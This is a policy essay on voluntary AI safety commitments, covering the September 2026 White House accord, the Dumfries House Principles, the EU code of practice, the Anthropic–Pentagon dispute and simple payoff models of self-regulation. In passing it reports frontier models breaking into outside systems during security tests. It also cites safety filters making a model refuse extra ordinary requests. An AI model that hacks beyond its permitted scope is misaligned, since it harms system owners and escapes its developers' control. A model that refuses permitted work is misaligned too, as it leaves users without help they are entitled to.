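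Anthropic's later conduct makes its explanation more believable. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was by September 2026 the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. A company that only wanted an excuse to race would have little reason to ask for limits that would also bind it. However, asking for a joint slowdown is much easier than slowing down, and Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime.

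### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which some reports list as SpaceX, its parent company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is just President Trump's preferred name for AI.

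The text fits on one page and sets out what companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
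2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The word "should" makes the layers sound like advice, but the signatories committed to them whether or not they become law.

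This design is better than the 2023 commitments, which included no auditor. The first layer also responds to a specific problem, the summer's break-ins during security tests. But every report goes to the company's own board. The accord does not provide for government review or for publishing the auditors' findings, so the public could not learn from it that an auditor had found serious faults. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest.

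Basu writes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had staff who saw the problem, as the accord's second layer requires, but they lacked the power to make executives act. Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence in 2024 that OpenAI gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. A board committee could help if staff can reach it directly and it is willing to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was reinstated five days later.

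Commentators disagree about the accord's value. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Even some signatories presented it as incomplete. According to Duball, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start". Amodei used almost the same words.

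The accord had no deadlines for two months. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed on some. The table lists the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) and what each one leaves up to the company.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left to the company |
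|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, budget and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor, what it may see and when it finishes |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | How soon the controls take effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the minimum is |
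| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether the meeting happens on time |

The last item is worded especially loosely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said in its statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed one.

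The accord's dates make it easier to check. By New Year's Day, journalists can ask six companies who their auditor is, and a company without one will be embarrassed. It will be much harder for journalists to find out whether the auditor has seen anything important.

### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, contain no dated commitments. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the ten principles in confidential talks with participants. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans must stay in control because the "stakes are ultimate", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Other principles call for caution at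 the frontier, a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens, and wider access to education, according to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*.

It is unclear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only that participants from these companies contributed to the text. It presents the principles as values against which people can judge their choices, and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

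No principle names an action or a date, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken one. The talks may still have been useful, because months of private conversation could build some of the trust that rivals need before they slow down together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the occasion to call for ten times more resources for research on safety and security. If he moved even a small part of his own company's budget to that research, it would be better evidence of the company's intentions than its support for the principles.

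### Companies that paid a price

Developers have sometimes given up money or an advantage for safety. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic probably lost an early lead in a market that was soon worth billions by waiting. The episode also shows why one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals do not know about it or share it.

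Safeguards can also have a continuing cost. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, filters against dangerous requests increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24% and made it refuse an extra 0.4% of ordinary requests. Anthropic has since used filters of this kind on its commercial models, as its policy required. This is a good example of a company keeping a costly promise. But Anthropic could reduce the cost through better engineering, and the filters did not stop it from selling the models.

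Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold Mythos from general release was a larger sacrifice. The company passed up sales of its most capable model and gave rivals time to catch up. However, the publicity made Anthropic look responsible and technically ahead, and it released a public version within months. Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision, so its leaders could have released the model without breaking a promise.

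OpenAI has given up less by delaying. In the summer of 2025 it twice postponed a model whose weights anyone could download, the second time for more safety tests, and released it in August. In September 2026 Sam Altman said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately loses little by waiting to list. Postponing the listing does not slow the development of any model, though it could still help, since a listed company would face more pressure to meet quarterly targets.

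In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Keeping the promise would have left less computing power for every other team, all of which also wanted it. The team's leaders resigned in May 2024, one of them complaining that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

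The best counterexample is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The company refused to drop its limits under direct pressure, and its designation as a supply-chain risk threatened its business with the government and government contractors. But these limits concerned how customers use a model, and keeping them did not require Anthropic to stop developing more capable models. The refusal also won the company admirers among its staff and the public, who could see exactly what it had refused to do.

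Companies have mostly kept promises to publish documents, join forums and set up teams, although some were months late. They have a much worse record on promises that would slow their research or take resources away from it. OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and several frameworks allow exceptions when safeguards would be most burdensome. It also seems to matter whether outsiders can check that a promise has been kept. Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but only insiders know how well a company protects its weights or how it divides its computing power.

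The evidence has gaps. Companies that protect their model weights without disclosing it look worse than they are, and a company might cancel a dangerous training run without telling anyone. Most of the public sacrifices came from Anthropic, so they may reflect the views of a few founders more than the industry as a whole. Leaders made several of these sacrifices without having promised to, so they could decide differently next time, or investors could replace them with people who would. The deadlines in December and January will test only whether six rich companies can hire auditors and hold meetings. A harder test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that is ready for release and a rival's model is due the same week.

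## The threat of legislation as an incentive

Companies often adopt voluntary rules when they fear that a government is about to impose harsher ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law. To campaign, consumers have to organise, learn about the issue and lobby. If the companies have already done enough, a law would add too little to justify that effort. Economists call heading off a law in this way pre-emption.

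Suppose a law would be worth 50 to consumers and winning it would cost them 20. They will campaign, and end up 30 better off. If companies voluntarily give them protection worth 31, the law would add only 19, so consumers won't campaign. Economists have similar models of a company that keeps a competitor out of its market, but that company tries to make the newcomer worse off, whereas here companies make their opponents better off so that they have less to gain from campaigning.

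### What the threat is worth to a developer

A developer cannot be sure whether a law will pass, so it has to compare expected costs. Suppose a voluntary rule would cost it 10 and a law would cost it 40. Without the voluntary rule, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 20. If adopting the rule cuts that chance to 20%, the law's expected cost falls to 8. The rule is worth adopting because it costs 10 and reduces the expected cost of the law by 12.

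Suppose legislators are less interested, and volunteering cuts the chance of a law from 30% to 10%. The expected cost falls by only 8, from 12 to 4, and the developer does better to do nothing. With these costs, volunteering has to cut the chance of a law by at least 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the chance is already below 25%, no voluntary rule can cut it by that much.

Self-regulation is therefore most attractive to developers when legislators take seriously any advice to legislate. In this model, developers have no reason to volunteer if the government will never act, yet people sometimes recommend voluntary rules because they think governments never will. The claim that governments ignore advice weakens the case for voluntary rules as well as the case for laws. Some case for voluntary rules remains, because developers may also fear lawsuits or want to build safe systems.

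A law that is certain to pass gives developers little reason to volunteer either. If volunteering lowers the chance of the law passing only from 100% to 95%, the developer's expected saving is only 2. The incentive is greatest when it is uncertain whether the law will pass and developers' behaviour could decide it.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American data about toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases more where membership had grown. This supports the model, but the threat of a law may not explain the whole effect, because people who join such groups may also buy from cleaner companies or complain to factory managers. Lyon mentions that companies may also take voluntary environmental measures because pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, and reducing it saves money.

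Applying the model to AI raises two difficulties. The first is that every developer benefits if a law fails, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Suppose five developers would cut the chance of a law by 30 percentage points if they all volunteered, with each contributing six points. A developer that volunteers alone pays 10 for an expected saving of 2.4. Each would prefer that the other four volunteer, so the threat of a law works better on an industry that can act as a group.

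The other difficulty is that legislators may reward promises as well as conduct. An empty promise might cost a developer 1 and still cut the chance of a law from 50% to 30%, which saves 8. The net gain is 7, compared with 2 for the real rule. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies that signed the White House accord were already taking some of its steps, or had previously promised to. Such an inexpensive promise is worth making even if it only slightly reduces the chance of a law. The threat of legislation makes companies keep their promises only if someone can detect a breach and legislators would then respond.

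### When heading off a law helps the public

Heading off a law need not harm the public. In the consumer example, consumers would gain 30 from the law after paying for the campaign, so companies must offer protection worth more than 30 to prevent the campaign. Consumers then end up slightly better off than under the law, and so do companies if the voluntary measure costs them less. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation, if it occurs, leaves everyone at least as well off once the costs of political influence are included.

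This result requires that the people who could campaign for a law are also the people at risk, but much of the harm from an AI disaster could fall on people in other countries, who have no vote on the law. It also requires that companies cannot withdraw the protection. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after about two and a half years, and anyone who had relied on that promise instead of campaigning for a law would have had to start again.

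The example with probabilities shows how weak a voluntary rule can be before it does harm. Suppose the law would prevent losses of 80 to the public. With a 50% chance of passing, it prevents 40 on average. If developers adopt a voluntary rule that prevents losses of V, and this lowers the chance of a law to 20%, the average becomes 0.8V + 16. This is at least 40 only if V is at least 30. A rule that would prevent losses of 40 if developers always followed it prevents 20 if they follow it half the time. The average is then 32, which is 8 less than if developers had not adopted the rule.

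Governments sometimes set up voluntary schemes themselves, offering publicity and technical help to companies that reach a goal. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, notes that earlier research treated these schemes as a cheaper substitute for clumsy regulation. In his more general model, governments may instead use them as weak tools when political opposition has made a pollution tax impossible. Such a scheme does not prevent legislation, because none was coming, but companies have more reason to block a tax if they expect a mild agreement in its place.

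The White House accord fits this second description better than the first. On the day of the signing, President Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development and said "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" bigger than the industrial revolution. The accord is very unlikely to have prevented a law from a president who had already ruled one out, though it could give members of Congress an excuse to wait.

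### Delay or preparation

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) of the campaign group Control AI gave five reasons why voluntary commitments could not deal with the risk of human extinction. They were writing before the first AI safety summit, in Britain, and had company safety frameworks in mind:

1. Development continues until a test shows danger, whereas other high-risk industries have to show that a project is safe before it starts.
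2. No outsider enforces the framework, and a company may set it aside if it thinks a competitor is reckless.
3. Nobody yet knows which safeguards would control the most advanced systems.
4. A company need not specify what it will do if it finds that a model is dangerous.
5. Tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

Their second point has proved particularly accurate, since several developers later wrote clauses about reckless rivals into their frameworks. The fourth was too sweeping, because Anthropic's first policy did promise a pause. Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to ban training models above a fixed amount of computing power, and to make companies prove that permitted models were safe.

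These criticisms show that the frameworks were inadequate, but not that they delayed a law. A law that required the same tests would have most of the same faults. To show delay, a critic would need evidence that legislators would have acted sooner if companies had promised nothing.

Defenders of voluntary commitments think such commitments make laws easier to pass. When seven companies made their promises to the Biden White House in July 2023, Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* expressed hope that the promises would "set the stage" for binding rules. That October, an executive order required companies to tell the government about large training runs, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* explained. The promises had not prevented the order, but an order is much easier to undo than a statute, and Trump later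 revoked this one.

State and European rules have lasted longer. Several large developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily for a year or more when California's SB 53 made them compulsory. A code of practice under the EU's AI Act also asks developers of the most capable models to write a framework and follow it. When companies already follow a practice, legislators can see that it is feasible, and the companies struggle to call it unbearable. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The accord that the companies signed two months later says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

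However, these laws mostly made mandatory what companies were already doing at little cost. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it, and the law contains no requirement like Anthropic's original promise to pause. A law based on company practice can prevent companies from abandoning that practice, but it may also treat the practice as sufficient.

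So the same promise can make a law both more likely and milder. A developer can therefore gain from volunteering even when it is sure that some law will pass. Suppose a harsh law would cost it 40 and a law modelled on its own framework would cost 15, and that volunteering raises the chance of the milder version from 30% to 80%. The expected cost of the law falls from 32.5 to 20, a saving of 12.5, which is more than the 10 the developer spends on volunteering.

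On the evidence so far, voluntary commitments have prepared the way for laws on transparency and reporting. Nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them, so the critics may still be right that the commitments made stricter laws less likely.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

State laws have been the most serious legislative threat to American developers, because Congress has passed so little. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to override state laws on AI. Lawyers call a federal override of state law pre-emption, which is different from the word's meaning in the economists' model.

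In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House opposed giving federal AI funds to states with burdensome rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republican lawmakers were again proposing to block enforcement of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers what followed.

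| Date | Federal move | Consequence for state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The House passes a ten-year ban on enforcing them | None, because the Senate removes the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order | A task force has the job of challenging them in court, and states with "onerous" laws lose some federal broadband money |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None unless Congress passes a law |
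| June 2026 | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a draft bill | Federal law would override them for three years |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a policy statement | The agency would regard laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | States could not add duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports |
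| November 2026 | Trahan proposes a "floor" | Laws more protective than the federal one would survive |

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the power to override state laws. Courts had not settled the point by the end of November. The attempts to override state laws may have affected legislators anyway. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have caused the change, though, because Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

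These attempts matter for self-regulation because they can remove the threat of legislation without requiring companies to do anything in return. In the earlier example, suppose a federal ban on state laws cuts the chance of a costly law from 50% to 10%. Volunteering can then save a developer at most 4, so it won't spend 10 on the voluntary rule. Campaigning to override state laws, as the Leading the Future network does, is also an alternative to self-regulation. If a campaign costs the developer 5 and cuts the chance of a law from 50% to 20%, the net gain is 7, compared with 2 from the voluntary rule.

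Unlike a simple ban, the FRONTIER Act would give developers relief from some state laws only if they accepted federal duties. The original bill would still prevent a state from responding to a new danger with stricter audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. One advantage of the draft was its time limit. States could have acted again after three years, so developers would have had a reason to behave well in the meantime. Trahan's floor would preserve more of the threat, but companies and states could spend years in court arguing over whether a state law is more protective than the federal one.

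### Whether the threat is credible

The heads of several frontier developers were asking for regulation in 2026, so it is unclear why a law would frighten them. In the earlier payoff example, if each developer bore 20 of the expected accident loss, a law that forced both to do the safety checks would leave each of them 10 better off than if both skipped them. Maxwell and colleagues assume that companies want to avoid legislation, so their model does not describe a developer that would benefit from it.

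A developer may even adopt voluntary rules to bring about a law. Innes and Sam list the hope of provoking stricter standards that "raise rivals' costs" among companies' possible motives. A law that requires good safeguards adds little cost for a developer that has already paid for them, but a careless rival has to start spending.

But a developer that welcomes one law can still fear another. After the midterm elections, Hashim thought Congress might consider making developers strictly liable for harm, even if they had taken reasonable care, or might suspend data centre construction. Either could cost a developer far more than reporting its incidents. Hashim also expected companies to soften their opposition to regulation, because they were wary of upsetting Congress and had to prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2028. If they do, it will be a sign that the threat is working, although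 asking for mild rules is also a sensible way to avoid harsh ones.

The midterms made an AI law more likely. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they need only four Republicans to pass most bills. But the party may not agree on which rules it wants. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect that pressure to produce results will divide the party, because many different types of Democrats won. The president could also veto a bill. Developers therefore have good reason to take seriously the threat of a transparency or auditing law, but less reason to expect a law that would stop a training run.

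Voluntary measures may also no longer reduce the threat of legislation, which grew with the election five weeks after the accord. If legislators have already decided to act, developers can influence the content of a law more than whether it passes. They would then gain most from measures that legislators can inspect and copy, such as an audit with published results.

### Moving abroad

A company that dislikes a law can threaten to leave the country. This limits the government's own threat, because a law can't cost the company more than leaving would. Suppose a developer could escape the law that costs 40 by moving abroad at a cost of 25. Self-regulation that cuts the chance of the law from 50% to 20% then saves the developer an expected 7.5 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 it costs. The threat works on this developer only if moving would cost more than about 33.

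Moving its head office abroad would not usually free a developer from regulation. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, and an American law could do the same. A developer would then have to give up its American customers to escape the law. It would also have to persuade its researchers to move, and a US government that regards AI as vital to national security would probably try to stop it from taking its best models abroad.

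Companies have usually stayed in a market when its government threatened or imposed restrictions. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. When Italy restricted ChatGPT that spring, OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data, and the service returned after about a month. Partial withdrawal is more common than leaving a market entirely. In 2024 Meta decided not to release a new model in the EU because it considered the regulators unpredictable. This cost Meta much less than leaving would have, and put some pressure on European officials.

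Developers can build new data centres abroad more easily than they can move existing ones. Trump suggested in September that local opposition could force data centres overseas, and after voters rejected them in the midterms, Elon Musk said that building them in space looked appealing. A government that limits training within its borders therefore faces a more serious risk of relocation than one that sets conditions on sales. A developer could train a model abroad and use it there for its own research without selling it. American officials could still restrict exports of the chips it would need, but they would have to want to stop the training rather than just move it abroad.

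## Rewards governments can offer: simpler compliance, contracts and waivers

Governments can also reward developers for accepting safety rules by making a law easier to comply with, buying from careful companies, waiving other rules, or giving money. The value of a reward depends on who pays for it, what a developer must do to earn it, and whether breaking the rules forfeits it. A reward achieves little if it goes only to developers that would have been careful anyway.

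### Europe's code of practice

The EU has tried simpler compliance on a large scale. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and respect copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Thirteen independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), the final version has 40 measures, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

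A developer that signs the safety chapter commits to more than many companies' own frameworks require. By the time it releases a model, it must send a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

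Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI keep all their legal duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the AI Office will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the law in another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and model access. Under the AI Act's penalty rules, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

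This reward costs the EU almost nothing and saves the AI Office work, because officials can check many companies against one text. But the public could be harmed if officials scrutinise signatories too lightly. The American 33/50 programme had this problem, since its members received fewer inspections.

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Google signed but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far.

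Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went well beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The best-known Chinese developers are also missing from the list of signatories.

xAI's partial signature is the most encouraging of these results. The company was late with its own safety framework and had released a model without a safety report only weeks before, so the code attracted at least one developer with a poor record. If the code had been a single document, xAI might have rejected all of it over copyright. The EU made a second voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, attractive in the same way. More than 180 organisations were on its first list of signatories, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

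### What enforcement has added since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that officials expected companies to have signed the code by then or to be following its chapters in another way.

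The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that officials had asked the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission sent some developers no request because it was already in close contact with them (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Virkkunen did not name them, so it is unclear whether signing the code had earned them lighter treatment.

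Signing did not protect companies after a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

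These investigations may fail, because the AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act therefore doesn't cover them. Stanciuc mentions a possible way round the exemption, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the code has no legal backing at the stage when an untested model may be most dangerous.

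Even where the law applies, the fine may be too low to deter violations. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion a year and a new model would raise its sales by 10%. Delaying the model by 45 days to finish the tests would cost it about $620 million. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, so a company that fears only the fine gains by skipping the tests unless the chance of receiving the full amount is above about 41%. Restricting the model's sale in Europe could cost the company more. But officials have to discover the breach first, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter described by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

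The code is the closest thing so far to a real test of making voluntary rules attractive to frontier developers, and nearly all the leading Western ones signed it. However, they were choosing between two ways of obeying a law. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it would still have the legal duties. The code's success is therefore weak evidence that a similar reward would attract developers in the United States, where a company that stays out of a voluntary scheme often has no comparable duty.

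### Safety as a condition of government contracts

Governments buy a lot of AI, and they can refuse to buy it from careless developers. A purchasing rule could set a minimum standard, such as an independent audit of every model an agency uses. It could also make safety part of each bid's score. If safety counts for 20 points out of 100, a careful developer can charge somewhat more than a careless rival and still win. Taxpayers would pay the difference in return for a safer product.

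American agencies already buy cloud computing this way, using only services that have passed a security assessment. In late 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a requirement for many contractors to have an outside assessor certify their cybersecurity. It had previously relied mostly on the contractors' word. A contractor that knowingly makes false claims about its compliance can owe three times what the government lost. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements.

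Contracts influence only companies that want them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies that now earn billions. Contracts may have a larger indirect effect, since banks and hospitals could copy the government's criteria.

The criteria also depend on who governs. That same month, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. His order shows that a purchasing rule can influence how developers design their models, but he issued it to keep "woke AI" out of government, not to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

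### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon was the opposite of a reward for safety. The company had supplied its Claude models for classified military work on terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of a person's life.

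When Hegseth's deadline of 27 February passed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress had created this power mainly to stop adversaries from sabotaging government equipment. The designation prevents military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so it goes much further than cancelling a contract. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted all lawful uses but said its contract still respected similar limits, which it tied to existing law and policy.

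The Pentagon's position is stronger than it may first appear. Elected officials, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how the armed forces act. The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that the law already forbade such surveillance. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask whether a company's policy permits the next step. An AI developer also keeps more influence over its product than a tank maker does, because it trains each new version and decides what the model will refuse.

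The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

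The majority's reasoning would apply to almost any developer that updates its models, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. It justifies caution about depending on one supplier but doesn't explain why only the company that had refused those terms received the designation. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else without restricting what its contractors use. The Pentagon might reply that a risky product is just as risky when a contractor uses it, but reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model make this less convincing.

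Other developers can see that a self-imposed limit may cost them more than the business it directly affects. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of its contract. A rival took its place the same day. In terms of the earlier payoff example, the government attached a negative reward to a safety commitment, so a developer that cared only about money would have done better not to make it.

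The dispute did not only hurt Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the next day, and the company went on to prepare a stock market listing. The limit in dispute also took away an option that a powerful customer wanted to keep. A developer that tests its models thoroughly or guards them against theft gives the Pentagon no such reason to object. Developers may therefore conclude that they can safely promise tests and security but should be wary of restricting what a government does with their models. That would be a bad outcome for anyone who fears governments' misuse of AI as much as accidents.

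### Waivers in exchange for safety plans

Governments can also waive an existing rule for a company that shows how it will protect people without that rule. They usually do this through a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, proposed in September 2025, would let an AI company ask the White House's science office to waive or modify federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years in all. The company would have to list the risks to health, safety and consumers in its application and explain how it would reduce them.

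Utah already makes such agreements under state law. In one announced in January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. In return, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This is a good safety plan because an official can count the reviews, whereas a promise to "monitor risks responsibly" would be almost impossible to enforce.

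Waiving a rule can harm the people it protected, unless the rule was obsolete or the company's own plan works at least as well. The official who approves the plan knows much less about its weaknesses than the company does. The EU's sandboxes carry less of this risk because companies in them still have to obey the AI Act, although authorities do not fine those that follow official guidance in good faith.

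Waivers suit companies that want to use AI in medicine or banking, where there are many rules to waive. A frontier developer in the United States has few federal duties that apply to the models themselves, so a sandbox offers it little. It may care much more about permission to build data centres and power plants, especially after the votes against data centres in the midterms.

President Biden tried something similar in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres to companies that met conditions including security standards. Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one that offered federal land and faster permits without requiring safety measures. Reviving Biden's approach could attract even the largest developers, but much of the opposition to data centres is local, and the federal government cannot waive a county's planning rules. Building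 permission is also hard to take back once the data centre exists. A lease or power contract that the government renews every few years would let it withdraw more of the reward if a developer stopped meeting the conditions.

### Subsidies, computing power and prizes

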